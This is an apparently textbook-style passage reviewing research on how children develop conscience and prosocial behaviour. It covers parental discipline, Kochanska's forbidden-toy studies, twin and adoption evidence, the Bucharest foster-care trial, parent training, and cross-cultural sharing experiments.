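Martin Hoffman, who saw early empathy in newborns' crying, also gave the most detailed account of how discipline might become conscience. *From Discipline to Internalization* (Hoffman, 2000) focuses on "discipline encounters", in which a parent tries to change a child's behaviour against the child's will. In Hoffman's 1963 study of preschoolers, parents made an average of two or three attempts per encounter, though one encounter took 17. The children complied in over 80% of encounters. But Hoffman is most interested in whether a child behaves well when no one is watching, which he calls the hallmark of moral internalisation.

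A boy who has just pulled a truck out of a girl's hands is looking at the truck and may barely notice that she is crying. His mother first has to get his attention, and Hoffman thinks the amount of pressure she uses matters. If she murmurs something from across the room, he will ignore her, and if she shouts or slaps him, he may be too frightened or angry to think about anyone but himself. If she holds his arm and says, "Look, she's crying because you took her truck," she is using an induction, which means she is directing him to the girl's distress and telling him that he caused it.

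Her distress now upsets him too, which Hoffman calls empathic distress. Because the boy knows he caused her distress, the feeling becomes guilt. He remembers the grab, the crying, his mother's words and the bad feeling as one sequence. With repetition, the sequence becomes what Hoffman (2000), in *Implications for Socialization and Moral Education*, calls an emotionally charged script, which no longer depends on the inductions that created it. The boy remembers what his mother pointed out but forgets that she said it, so the thought seems to be his own. When he next reaches for someone's toy, he feels some of the guilt in advance, and it may stop him.

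This partly solves Aristotle's causal problem, because it explains how outside pressure could leave a child with a motive that still works when nobody else is there. It assumes that children start with an ability to share other people's distress, which fits the evidence from infants. It is less helpful for explaining norms whose victims are hard to see, such as rules against cheating a large company. Researchers cannot observe a script directly, so they have tested whether children whose parents use induction feel more empathy and treat other people better.

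### Reasons, force and withdrawn affection

Hoffman compared induction with power assertion and love withdrawal. Power assertion means using force, threats or the loss of privileges. Love withdrawal means showing the child that he has lost the parent's affection for now, for example by refusing to speak to him. Hoffman argued that power assertion makes a child worry about punishment and love withdrawal makes him worry about his mother, so he doesn't think much about the victim in either case. Most parents use a mixture. Hoffman cited a 1995 poll in which 80% of 1,250 American adults said they had spanked their children, though he thought many educated middle-class parents preferred induction.

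Julia Krevans and John Gibbs tested the theory in 1996 with 78 American pupils in the sixth and seventh grades, using information from the children, their mothers and their teachers. Children whose parents relied more on induction than on power assertion showed more empathy, and children with more empathy did more to benefit others. Empathy also statistically accounted for the link between induction and this prosocial behaviour, as Hoffman's sequence predicts. Support for guilt's role in the sequence was more mixed. Krevans and Gibbs measured everything at about the same time, so they couldn't establish which came first.

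Yavuz, Dys and Malti (2022), in *Parental discipline, child inhibitory control and prosocial behaviors*, looked for a similar indirect link, through sympathy, between parental discipline and prosocial behaviour. They compared four practices in children of three ages: power assertion, love withdrawal, induction and expressions of disappointment. Induction was associated with more prosocial behaviour at all three ages, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM study reveals new insights on impact of disciplining children*. The association between disappointment and sympathy depended on the child's age.

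Elizabeth Gershoff's 2002 meta-analysis found, across 15 studies, that children whose parents used corporal punishment scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on moral internalisation. Some of the studies she reviewed found that smacking made children comply immediately, which may be why parents keep doing it.

Researchers disagree about parents' use of guilt. Hoffman wants parents to make children feel it, but *Maternal and Paternal Parenting and Child Prosocial Behavior*, a meta-analysis of studies that measured both parents, lists "guilt-induction" with shaming and love withdrawal as manipulative forms of control. The two views are compatible if what matters is whether the guilt is about the person harmed ("You hurt her") or the parent ("after all I do for you"). Malti, Galarneau and Peplak (2021), in *Moral Development in Adolescence*, similarly distinguish ethical guilt, which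 responds to harm or unfairness, from shame, which is mostly about oneself. Adolescents who expect to feel ethical guilt tend to be less aggressive, whereas shame can make aggression more likely.

The associations between parenting style and prosocial behaviour are small. *Parenting and prosocial behaviors* (2020), a meta-analysis with 124 samples or studies, found a correlation of 0.17 between prosocial behaviour and authoritative parenting, which is warm and firm and gives reasons. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.) Authoritarian parenting, which demands obedience without explaining, had a correlation of −0.11. The results were similar for individualistic and collectivistic cultures and for infants, children and adolescents. Authoritative parenting was also associated with slightly less of the most altruistic kind of helping, but this finding is unexpected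 and unexplained, so it supports only tentative conclusions.

*Maternal and Paternal Parenting and Child Prosocial Behavior* is a meta-analysis of 29 studies with 14,627 participants. After allowing for the other parent's behaviour, the correlation between parenting and children's prosocial behaviour was 0.12 for mothers and 0.10 for fathers. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences between children that goes with differences in parenting, which is between 1% and 1.5% for each parent. The paper does not use causal language because too few of the studies were experiments.

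### Hearing the message and accepting it

In 1994, Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued that psychologists had focused too much on parents' discipline techniques and too little on how children interpreted them. They proposed that children internalise a parent's message in two steps, first perceiving it accurately and then accepting it.

Either step can fail. A father who says "That wasn't very nice" may mean that his son should never snatch, while the boy hears only that his father is in a bad mood. Clear, consistent messages suited to the child's age make the first step easier. At the second step, a child might understand the rule but reject it because his sister snatches and nobody stops her. He is more likely to accept a rule that seems fair, comes from someone he wants to please, and leaves him feeling that he has chosen to follow it. Induction often helps with both steps, but on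 this view it has no special power, and a ten-year-old who has heard the same explanation forty times may stop listening.

In 2003, Ariel Knafo and Shalom Schwartz asked 547 Israeli adolescents, aged 16 to 18, which values their parents wanted them to hold, and compared their answers with the parents' own. The adolescents were more accurate when they saw their parents as warm and responsive and when their parents agreed with each other. They were less accurate when they saw their parents as autocratic or indifferent. An autocratic parent may therefore pass on a value badly because the child does not properly understand it.

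Donald, Bradshaw and colleagues (2021) combined studies from families and many other settings, and found that people who felt autonomous behaved more prosocially, while people who felt controlled behaved more antisocially. In *Socializing Children*, Grusec and Davidov (2021) now doubt that socialisation follows any single principle. They think that parents influence children in different ways when comforting them, playing with them, correcting them and teaching them a skill. If so, a parent could be good at explaining rules but poor at comforting, and a general measure of "good parenting" would not distinguish these abilities.

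### Left alone with the toys

Most of the studies above relied on questionnaires. Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, has instead observed children over several years, in community samples of about a hundred families each.

Kochanska's best-known measure is a stricter version of the forbidden-toy experiment. A mother tells her toddler not to touch some attractive toys on a low shelf. Later she gives the child a dull job, such as sorting plastic cutlery, and leaves the room. In some versions a stranger comes in, plays with the forbidden toys with obvious enjoyment, then leaves. Every few seconds, coders behind a one-way mirror record whether the child is working, looking at the toys or playing with them. For older children, Kochanska added games that are almost impossible to win without cheating, with a prize for winning and no adult in the room. She also used stories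 about moral problems, as well as staged accidents in which an object that supposedly belonged to the experimenter came apart in the child's hands.

The toy test may measure only obedience, and a child may also pass it because she is good at stopping herself. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* cites several studies in which children with better inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a tempting response, also followed rules better. The cheating games partly share this weakness, but the staged accidents do not, because a child who looks distressed over a broken object isn't resisting temptation.

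Kochanska also distinguishes two kinds of compliance while the mother is still in the room. In committed compliance, the child takes up the task as if it were her own idea. She collects blocks without reminders after being told to tidy up, or shakes her head at the forbidden shelf and tells herself "no touch". In situational compliance, she puts a block away each time her mother prompts her and stops when the prompts stop. A questionnaire might score both children as equally obedient, but the children who showed committed compliance were the ones who tended to leave the forbidden toys alone once their mothers had gone.

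Kochanska traces willing compliance to what she calls a mutually responsive orientation, in which parent and child each pay attention to what the other wants and enjoy being together. Her team measures this by watching the pair for hours as they cook, play and do chores. She argues that children in such relationships come to feel that both sides owe each other cooperation, and go along with a mother's rules much as they would with a friend's plan for a game. She found that these children also did better on later tests of conscience.

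A 1989 experiment by Keng-Ling Lay, Everett Waters and Kathryn Park gives some causal support to the idea that children cooperate more when parents are responsive to them. Preschoolers complied more readily with their mothers just after the mothers had followed their lead in play, and putting children in a good mood had a similar effect. The experiment showed only short-term compliance, though, and cheerful children may simply agree to more.

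Early conscience seems to have lasting importance. In one of Kochanska's samples, parents and teachers rated children as more competent and better behaved at 80 months if the children had followed both parents' rules without supervision as toddlers and preschoolers. For mothers' rules, this link was mediated by what Kochanska calls the moral self, the extent to which children at five and a half described themselves as bothered by doing wrong.

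### Fearful and fearless children

If guilt depends on feeling uneasy, a child who rarely feels uneasy should be harder to discipline. Kochanska tested this in *Multiple pathways to conscience for children with different temperaments* (1997). She assessed 103 children at age two or three, 99 of them again at four, and 90 at five. She judged their fearfulness from their mothers' ratings and from how they reacted to odd or mildly risky things, such as a stranger or an unfamiliar toy.

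Among fearful toddlers, those whose mothers used gentle discipline with little force had a stronger conscience at four. Kochanska suggests that a quiet reproof makes such a child just anxious enough to pay attention. Gentle discipline made no such difference to fearless toddlers, perhaps because it barely troubled them. Fearless toddlers had a stronger conscience at four and five if they were securely attached to their mother or if she was responsive to them. These children may follow rules because they like the relationship and want it to go well.

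*Temperament as a moderator of pathways to conscience in children* (2000) replaced the fearfulness ratings with a physical measure, the change in the skin's electrical activity when a child is aroused, and found a similar pattern in the same children. The mothers' opinions of their children are therefore less likely to have produced the result.

Kochanska, Aksan and Joy, in *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, report two further long-term studies of new families, which only partly replicated the earlier findings. In both, a good relationship with the mother predicted better outcomes for fearless children, but in the study that included fathers, the relationship with the father did not. Fearful children did worse if their fathers used a lot of power assertion. All these effects depended on measurements from the child's second year.

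The samples are small for this kind of claim. Splitting a hundred children by temperament leaves about fifty in each group, and a correlation of 0.3 among fifty children is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to just over 0.5. The finding about fearless children and their mothers deserves some confidence because it recurred in three samples. The age limits and the difference between mothers and fathers are more doubtful.

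### Talk about feelings and wrongdoing

Parents also talk about right and wrong when nobody is in trouble, such as when they read stories, go over the day at bedtime or discuss what a neighbour's child did. A child may take in more from these conversations because he isn't angry or trying to keep a toy.

Celia Brownell and colleagues (2013) recorded parents reading picture books with their toddlers. They tested sharing in one study, with children aged 18 and 24 months, and helping in another, with children aged 18 and 30 months. In both studies, the children who shared or helped more had parents who more often asked them to name and explain the characters' feelings ("Why is he sad?"). How often the parents named feelings themselves was not clearly related to sharing or helping. The child's own effort to work out what someone felt may be what matters, which is close to what constructivists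 would predict.

Deborah Laible and Ross Thompson found something similar in 2000 with about 40 four-year-olds. Mothers and children talked about times when the child had behaved well or badly. Children whose mothers spoke more about people's feelings, and about acts being good or bad, scored higher on tests of conscience like Kochanska's. Talking about rules and the consequences of breaking them did not have the same association. In a 2002 study, Laible and Thompson observed 64 mothers in conflict with their 30-month-old toddlers. Toddlers whose mothers gave reasons and looked for compromises showed more conscience six months later. Because conscience was measured later, this is better evidence of the mother's influence than a single session would be, although mothers probably also find it easier to reason and compromise with a reasonable toddler.

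Such talk remains useful as children get older, though its purpose changes. A seven-year-old already knows that hitting hurts, and is trying to work out what it means that he hit someone anyway. In 2014, Holly Recchia, Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues asked 100 mothers to talk with their child, aged 7, 11 or 16, about a time the child had helped a friend and a time the child had hurt one. When discussing the harm, mothers often tried to get the child to face it without deciding that he was a bad person.

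### Harris's objection

Judith Rich Harris, an American writer of textbooks on child development, came to believe that the evidence did not support what she had written in them about parents. She made her case in a 1995 article and in *The Nurture Assumption* (1998).

Her first argument is about genes. Suppose that people who easily feel others' distress tend to use induction with their children, explaining how the victim feels, and that this sensitivity is partly heritable. Their children would be empathic and kind whether or not anyone used induction, and Krevans and Gibbs would have found the same correlations.

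Her second point is that children influence how their parents treat them. For example, it is easier to reason with a child who listens. Xiaojia Ge and colleagues found evidence of this in a 1996 study of adopted adolescents. Those whose biological parents had histories of antisocial behaviour or substance abuse tended to be more hostile, and their adoptive parents treated them more harshly. The adoptive parents did not share the children's genes, so the most likely explanation is that the children's behaviour drew out the harshness.

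Harris also argued that children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from their peers. She pointed out that immigrants' children end up with their friends' accent rather than their parents'. Like Piaget, she thought that parents got too much of the credit, but he valued peers as equals to bargain with, while she saw them as a group whose norms a child wants to share. She accepted that parents affect how a child behaves at home and whether parent and child get on, but doubted that this influence carries over to the playground or lasts into adulthood.

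The accent example is good, but accents may be unusual. A child gains nothing by speaking differently from her friends, but she can be kinder than they are and still get on with them. Families also pass on religion and political loyalties to some extent. The first two arguments are harder to answer, and they apply to nearly every study so far in this section, including Kochanska's.

### What twins can show

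Harris relied heavily on twin studies. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together in the same home, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, the extra similarity probably comes from genes.

Suppose that researchers rate many pairs of twins for helpfulness, and that the ratings correlate at 0.60 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins. Three things might contribute to the differences between children: genes (A), shared environment (C), and everything that makes even identical twins differ, including errors in the ratings (E). Then:

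- for identical twins, A + C = 0.60
- for fraternal twins, ½A + C = 0.40

Subtracting the second line from the first gives ½A = 0.20, so A = 0.40 and genes account for 40% of the differences. Shared environment accounts for the other 0.20 of the identical twins' similarity of 0.60. E is the remainder, 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

Knafo and Robert Plomin applied a more elaborate version of this method in 2006 to 9,424 pairs of British twins, whose parents rated their prosocial behaviour at the ages of two, three, four and seven. At two, genes accounted for 32% of the differences on average and shared environment for 47%. By seven, the genetic share had risen to 61% and the share due to shared environment had fallen to 3%. Teachers' ratings at seven gave similar results. These figures imply that fraternal twins' ratings correlated at about 0.63 at two and about 0.34 at seven.

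On the face of it, this strongly supports Harris. Growing up with the same parents made seven-year-olds hardly any more alike in kindness than their genes alone would have. The high figure at age two is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one parent rated both twins, and a parent who thinks well of toddlers in general will make any pair look similar.

Parents can affect their children even when the estimate for shared environment is near zero, because "shared" covers only influences that make siblings more alike. If a mother is warmer with one twin than with the other and this makes them different, the method counts her influence under E. Kochanska's findings raise a subtler problem. Suppose a mother disciplines both twins gently, and this works only on fearful children. It will work on both identical twins or on neither, since their temperaments are similar, but it may work on only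 one of two fraternal twins. The identical twins therefore end up more alike, and the calculation attributes the whole effect to genes, even though it depended on the mother's discipline.

Twin studies also describe only the differences among the families in the sample. If nearly all British parents tell their children not to hurt people, this can't explain why some British children are kinder than others, however much it affects them all. E includes the effects of parents as well as peers, illness, luck and measurement error, so a large E does not support Harris's argument that peers matter more than parents.

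### Same genes, different treatment

Comparing identical twins with each other helps address the objection about genes. Inherited genes cannot explain differences between them, so if the twin who is treated more harshly behaves worse, something else is responsible. Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (2004) asked the mothers of 565 pairs of five-year-old identical twins to talk about each child, and scored how warm and how negative they sounded. Twins whose mothers spoke of them with more negativity and less warmth than of their co-twins later had more antisocial behaviour problems, including in their teachers' ratings, even after the researchers accounted for behaviour at five. The teachers' ratings matter because Harris's theory confines a mother's influence mostly to the home.

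Rebecca Waller and colleagues (2018) used the same design to study callous-unemotional traits in 227 pairs. These traits are a lack of guilt and of concern for others, and in some children they precede adult psychopathy. The twin who received harsher and less affectionate parenting had more of them. These traits are much closer to moral values than general bad behaviour is. But the study measured parenting and traits at the same time, so a mother may have been harsher with one twin because he was already more callous, for some reason other than genes.

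Adoption separates the two influences differently, since the biological mother provides the genes and the adoptive mother provides the home. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 US families who had adopted a child soon after birth. They asked the biological mothers about their antisocial behaviour, and filmed the adoptive mothers with the child at 18 months to see how often they praised and encouraged good behaviour. At 27 months, children whose biological mothers had been more antisocial showed more callous-unemotional behaviour, even though they had little or no contact with those mothers. So Harris was right that some of the resemblance between parents and children is genetic.

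Children whose adoptive mothers used more praise and encouragement showed less callous behaviour. When adoptive mothers used a great deal of both, the biological mother's history no longer predicted how callous the child was. The study rules out shared genes as the only reason kind mothers have kind children. Some doubt remains because pleasant toddlers may attract more praise, and adoption agencies choose families who are mostly stable and well-off.

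### The Bucharest trial

To remove the remaining doubts, researchers would have to assign children to families at random, which they normally cannot do. In Bucharest in 2001, however, thousands of abandoned children lived in state institutions, and there was hardly any foster care. Charles Zeanah, Nathan Fox and Charles Nelson recruited 136 institutionalised children between six and 31 months old and randomly assigned half to foster families that the project paid and supported. The others received care as usual and could leave the institution if a place elsewhere became available.

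Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported on callous-unemotional traits in 2015, when the children were about twelve. Children who had lived in an institution had more of these traits than Romanian children who had always lived with their families. Boys assigned to foster care had fewer of the traits than boys assigned to care as usual, but foster care made no reliable difference among girls.

Humphreys and her colleagues then found that caregivers' sensitivity to the child's distress statistically accounted for the boys' benefit, while the security of the child's attachment did not. This is consistent with the idea that children learn to care about others' distress partly by having someone care about theirs. But the boys were randomly assigned to families, not to levels of caregiver sensitivity, so this part of the finding is correlational.

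The trial is the clearest evidence that a child's upbringing can cause differences in concern for others. But many of the children spent their first year or more in large groups with changing shifts of staff, so the trial is better evidence of the harm of having almost no parenting than of the effects of ordinary differences in parenting. The difference also appeared in only one sex, so the finding needs to be replicated, but another such trial is unlikely.

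### Training parents

The families in trials of parent training are closer to ordinary ones. In Incredible Years, one of the most widely studied programmes, groups of parents watch short films of family life, practise letting the child lead their play, and learn to praise good behaviour, set clear limits and replace smacking with brief time-outs. Parents usually join because their young child is aggressive or defiant. Researchers give some of them the course and make others wait for it.

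Ankie Menting, Bram Orobio de Castro and Walter Matthys combined 50 studies of the programme in 2013. Disruptive behaviour fell by 0.27 of a standard deviation compared with the control groups, and prosocial behaviour rose by 0.23. A rise of that size would put the average child in the trained group ahead of about 59% of the control group, compared with 50% if the programme had no effect. The effects were larger for children with more serious problems at the start.

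Genes can't explain this result, and neither can children's effects on their parents, because the parents' behaviour changed first. Harris could point out that much of the evidence comes from parents rating their own children after spending months on a course they hoped would work. Some long-term results are harder for her to dismiss. Stephen Scott and colleagues (2014) traced children from two English trials seven to ten years later. In one trial, clinics had been treating the children for severe antisocial behaviour. As adolescents, those whose parents had taken the course had fewer antisocial personality traits than the comparison group. In the other trial, which had recruited children at milder risk from the community, no benefit remained.

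It is uncertain what changed in these children. *Changes in Prosocial Behaviors Among Children With Behavioral Problems*, a study of Incredible Years, notes that people may help others for recognition or for something in return, as well as because they care. A child who shares more after the course may have learned that sharing brings praise. Researchers could test this by using Kochanska's methods to observe what children of trained parents do when the children are alone.

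### How much parents cause

By these standards, parents demonstrably affect how aggressive a child is, and their effect on helpfulness and concern for others is smaller or less certain. Within the ordinary range of families the effect is modest. When a course improves the parenting of a child who already has problems, it is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The correlations in ordinary samples are 0.10 to 0.17, and they shrink further after allowing for shared genes. Whether a child grows up in a family or an institution matters more, at least for boys.

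None of the trials separately tested induction, in which a parent points out the victim's feelings, for example by explaining to a boy that a girl is crying because he took her truck. Parents on these courses also learn to play, praise, set limits and stay calm, so researchers can't attribute the benefit to induction. Hoffman's sequence fits the correlations and is a plausible account of how a child comes to feel guilty in private. But so far the experiments support warmth, encouragement and consistent limits more directly than they support induction.

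## Comparisons of children across communities

Twin studies miss the effect of anything that nearly every family in a population does. Researchers have to compare communities that raise children differently to detect it. Shweder compared judgements about food and funerals through interviews in India and Chicago. Other researchers have since compared children's behaviour by having them play the same simple games in cities, farming villages and groups of foragers.

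### Refusing an unfair share

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. The children lived in Boston, Dakar (Senegal) and a small Canadian town, and in villages in India, Mexico, Peru and Uganda. Two children of the same sex and similar age sat facing each other while an experimenter laid out food treats for both. One child, the decider, could accept the division or refuse it, in which case neither child got anything.

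The experimenter sometimes offered each child one treat and sometimes offered an unequal division. In the unequal divisions, some deciders were offered one treat and the other child four. For other deciders, these amounts were reversed. If deciders refused unequal divisions more often than equal ones, the researchers took this as an aversion to inequality.

In all seven societies, children came to refuse a smaller share than their partner's. American and Canadian children did so by age four to six, and children in the Maya village in Mexico by about ten. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did children also come to refuse a larger share, and they did so several years later.

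The first kind of refusal is weak evidence of a sense of fairness. A child who turns down one sweet so that another child won't get four leaves them both with nothing, and she may be acting out of spite or a wish not to fall behind. Part of her motive may not concern the other child at all. In an earlier American experiment, McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (*Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, 2013) found that children of every age tested refused some of the smaller shares even when nobody was there to receive the larger one. Eight- and nine-year-olds refused the larger share only when they had a partner.

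Giving up four treats because someone else would get only one looks more like a moral value. Blake and colleagues suggest that Western children grow up with strong norms of equality, or worry earlier about their reputation among other children. Neither explanation obviously fits Uganda. Blake's team notes that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have passed on Western norms, but didn't test this.

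Children who accepted the larger share may still have cared about fairness, because refusing it would have taken away the other child's only treat. In the 2016 experiment with parents, many village children in Andhra Pradesh gave away most of their sweets after watching a generous parent. Yet children from villages in the same state did not reliably refuse the larger share in the inequity game. Perhaps they were willing to give food away but not to waste it. The game measures whether children will waste food to prevent inequality, and communities can differ more in this than in their sense of fairness. Some of these children may also start refusing the larger share when they are older.

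### When sharing starts to follow local adults

House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, gave 326 children aged 3 to 14 choices about sharing food that involved no waste. The children came from Los Angeles, a Fijian island, Aka foragers in the Central African Republic, Himba herders in Namibia, Shuar farmers in Ecuador and Martu people in Australia, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering. In one game, a child could take two pieces of food and leave a familiar child sitting opposite with none, or take one and let the other child have one. In the other game, the child got one piece either way and decided only whether the other child got one too. The researchers also ran both games with nobody sitting opposite, to check that children weren't choosing the equal option for reasons unrelated to the other child.

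In the game where choosing the equal tray meant giving up a piece, children chose it 34% of the time when another child was there and 22% when nobody was. In the game where they gave up nothing, the figures were 60% and 51%. So children did take the other child into account, although most kept both pieces when sharing meant giving one up.

In the game where children could share without giving anything up, children in all six societies became more generous with age, and the societies hardly differed. In the game where sharing meant keeping less for themselves, they shared less and less until middle childhood, which begins at around six. After that the societies diverged, and older children's sharing became closer to that of adults in their own society.

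House and colleagues had predicted this. They think that a community's norms matter most where they conflict with self-interest, since people need little persuading to be kind when they give up nothing by it. The timing also fits the Boston sticker experiment, in which three-year-olds knew that they should share but only seven- and eight-year-olds did, so children may learn a norm years before they are willing to make sacrifices to follow it.

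The curves for individual societies are less certain than the overall pattern. Only 35 Aka and 22 Martu children took part, spread over a wide range of ages, so the statistical model used data from all six groups to fill the gaps. The early decline is doubtful too, because it did not reappear in a later study where the recipient was absent and anonymous. Young children may share more when they can see the recipient's face.

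### Telling children what is right

Older children might come to resemble local adults by copying what adults do or by learning what adults think is right. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, tried to find out how much the second matters. They tested 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults in eight societies, from foragers to residents of large cities. Each person chose whether to keep two tokens or give one of them to an anonymous recipient. Participants later exchanged the tokens for rewards.

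Before choosing, everyone watched a short video of a local adult thinking aloud about the two options. In one version, the adult said sharing was right and keeping both tokens was wrong. In a second, the adult said the opposite, and in a third, that both were all right. The adult never made a choice that children could imitate. In six of the societies, the researchers assigned children to the three videos at random.

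Compared with the neutral video, hearing that sharing was right multiplied children's odds of sharing by about four, while hearing that keeping both was right cut the odds to a little over a third of what they were. If 30% of children would have shared after the neutral video, about 65% would have shared after the generous message and about 14% after the selfish one.

The generous message had a reliable effect by age four in Berlin and Phoenix. The effect became reliable at about six to eight in La Plata, Argentina, in Pune, India, among the Shuar, and among the Wichí of Argentina. At about eight, children who had seen only the neutral video began to make choices similar to those of adults in their own society, and the resemblance became reliable at about ten.

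The adults had all seen the neutral video. They shared 54% of the time in Phoenix but only 20% of the time among the Shuar and among Hadza foragers in Tanzania. After choosing, adults in seven of the societies said which of the other two messages was more correct. They were more likely to have shared if they favoured the generous message, and also if other people in their society favoured it, whatever their own view.

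Children were randomly assigned to the videos, so this is good evidence that an adult's statement about what is right can immediately change what a child does. It is weaker evidence about values, because the experimenter had just asked the children to repeat which option was "right", and some may simply have done what the adults seemed to want. House and colleagues raise this possibility for the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix. The researchers did not check whether the effect lasted until the next day.

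The researchers argue that all children develop the same readiness to follow norms, and that this readiness is why societies end up differing. Their evidence is mostly that children become more responsive to stated norms and more like local adults at around the same age. The study tested each child once, so it can't show whether children who respond more strongly to a stated norm later become more like the adults around them. Older children in Pune and on the island of Tanna, in Vanuatu, were exceptions, sharing less than local adults did. Adults in both places were split over which message was correct, and the researchers suggest that this may have left children with no clear standard to follow.

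### Games and daily life

In *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, Crittenden and Zes (2015) found that children shared food more often, and in larger amounts, as they got older, although the Hadza would seem ungenerous if judged by the game alone. The children favoured relatives to some extent, and most of the sharing went both ways, among relatives and non-relatives alike. A child used to sharing with people who share with her may see little reason to give a sweet to someone she will never identify. House and colleagues had warned in 2013 that people in all six of their societies cooperate a great deal in daily life, and that behaviour in the games might not predict it.

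*Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* reports that adults' refusals in the children's inequity game depended on the reward offered. Blake and colleagues found the same pattern of refusals for more and less valuable treats within each society, which makes it less likely that the treats explain their results. This finding doesn't show whether refusing food from a visiting adult is ordinary in Boston and rude in a Peruvian village.

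Most of these comparisons also use a single site to represent a whole country. The Mexican children in the inequity game came from a community of about 500 people, and many of the paired children already knew each other, which may be why they were slow to object to getting less. Communities differ in size, wealth, schooling and religion at the same time, and researchers can't tell which difference matters from only seven or eight communities.

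### Learning by pitching in

Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) report in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* that children in many rural communities fetch water, collect firewood, prepare food, run errands and look after younger siblings. Some begin to help around the home at 14 months. Adults there seldom explain a task at length, and children learn mostly by watching and pitching in.

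Suppose a five-year-old girl follows her older sister to the well with a small can. She is doing work the household needs, and she learns to draw water and carry it without spilling. She may also learn, without being lectured about helpfulness, that people in her family rely on each other and that she has to help when it is her turn, even if she doesn't feel like it. This is close to what Aristotle and Xunzi meant by acquiring a virtue through practice.

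Other children do much of the teaching. Zeidler and colleagues cite research on foragers in Tanzania and Congo, where children did more of the teaching about how to find food than adults did. Piaget thought children learn fairness by bargaining with equals, but in a mixed-age group the older children know more and may be in charge. A four-year-old who follows her older brother's group has to learn when to obey, when to insist on a turn and, later, how to look after someone smaller. Mixed-age groups seem a promising way to learn several norms at once, though their effect is hard to separate from that of everything else these children do.

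Parents ask toddlers for help in different ways, even where toddlers help at similar ages. Zeidler and colleagues describe studies in which German mothers asked, pleaded and explained, while Brazilian mothers made serious and insistent requests. In Germany, toddlers' helping was connected with concern for the other person, but in India it was more closely connected with how much their mothers valued obedience. Toddlers who help in the same way may therefore be learning different reasons for helping.

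If daily work makes children helpful, those who do more of it should also be quicker to help other children. Zeidler and colleagues' own experiment provides some evidence on this from 336 children aged four to nine. The children were from Germany; two farming communities, the Quechua in Bolivia and the Kikuyu in Kenya; a Samburu herding community in Kenya; and two foraging communities, the ≠Akhoe Hai||om of Namibia and the Wichí. One child watched another of the same age play a marble game and run into two problems. Either marbles spilled through a hidden hole, which the player could deal with alone, or a box wouldn't open and only the watching child knew how to open it.

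In all six societies, the estimated chance that a child would help was between 75% and 88% with the box and between 45% and 76% with the spilled marbles. Children also became more discerning between the ages of four and nine, as help with the marbles fell by 20 to 27 percentage points in every society while help with the box held steady.

Quechua children helped the most and Kikuyu children the least, though farming families in both communities expect major contributions from children. German children, who have few duties at home, were in between, so the amount of work expected of children did not explain the differences. Upbringing seemed to affect how children helped more than whether they did. German children both explained the box and opened it 34% of the time, compared with 7% to 12% elsewhere. Their parents similarly explain things while demonstrating them.

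This counts against the idea that children need chores to become helpful. But helping took little effort and interrupted nothing important. The girl with the can might differ from a German child mainly in what she does when she is tired and the well is far away, and the marble game couldn't measure that. All the children also attended school, some irregularly, so the study provides little evidence about children who spend the whole day working.

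### Toddlers who give away food

Well before middle childhood, communities may begin to influence whether children give away things they want for themselves. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020) found that 19-month-olds in Seattle repeatedly handed sweet, nutritious food to a stranger who seemed to want it. In a second experiment, some infants who were likely to be hungry also gave the food away. Researchers have not seen chimpanzees spontaneously give strangers such valued food.

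*Altruistic helping in hungry human infants*, the team's own summary, reports that infants with siblings gave more than others, as did infants from Asian or Hispanic/Latino families. The researchers think this is because these infants had more chances to interact with other people and more experience of people depending on one another.

In *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others*, Barragan and Meltzoff (2021) combined these 96 infants with another 96 and looked at how often each one gave. An infant's experimental group accounted for about 21% of the variation, and siblings and family background together accounted for a further 6%.

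This association is modest, and its cause is uncertain. The researchers compared broad ethnic categories and did not measure what the families did at home. "Asian" covers families with very different customs, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how many adults looked after the child. The link with siblings is easier to interpret, but it is still a correlation. The original finding comes from one laboratory, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation has awarded a grant connected with replicating it.

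The toddlers in Seattle seem more generous than many older children. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, describes a study in which three- and five-year-olds from seven cultural groups divided six or seven pieces of food between themselves and an experimenter. In four of the groups, the most common response was to keep everything. When the items were more valuable, children in all but one group were overwhelmingly selfish. This may be because the adult in Seattle plainly wanted the food, while the experimenter in the other study was only someone to divide it with. Toddlers may respond to a visible need without having any general idea that people should share.

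### A moral circle that can shrink

Philosophers use the phrase "moral circle" for all those whose welfare a person thinks matters morally. Paul Bloom and others think that this circle starts small and that reason and culture widen it. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) argue in *When development constricts our moral circle* that in several domains the circle instead narrows as children develop.

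Their main evidence comes from a study of five- to ten-year-olds in five countries. The children heard about a child who had fallen over or was hungry, and were asked whether a bystander had to help. The bystander was the child's parent, a friend or a stranger. Younger children in all five countries tended to say yes, whoever the bystander was. In the United States and Germany, older children thought only parents had to help. In India and Japan, older children generally still said friends and strangers had to help as well, and in Uganda they were even more likely than younger children to say so.

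Children's judgments about physical distance follow a similar pattern, at least in the United States. Five- to nine-year-olds judged whether a bystander had to help an adult who was near or far away. The younger children more often said yes regardless of distance, and gave reasons such as "She might have broken her leg". Older children were more likely to say that people can choose what to do.

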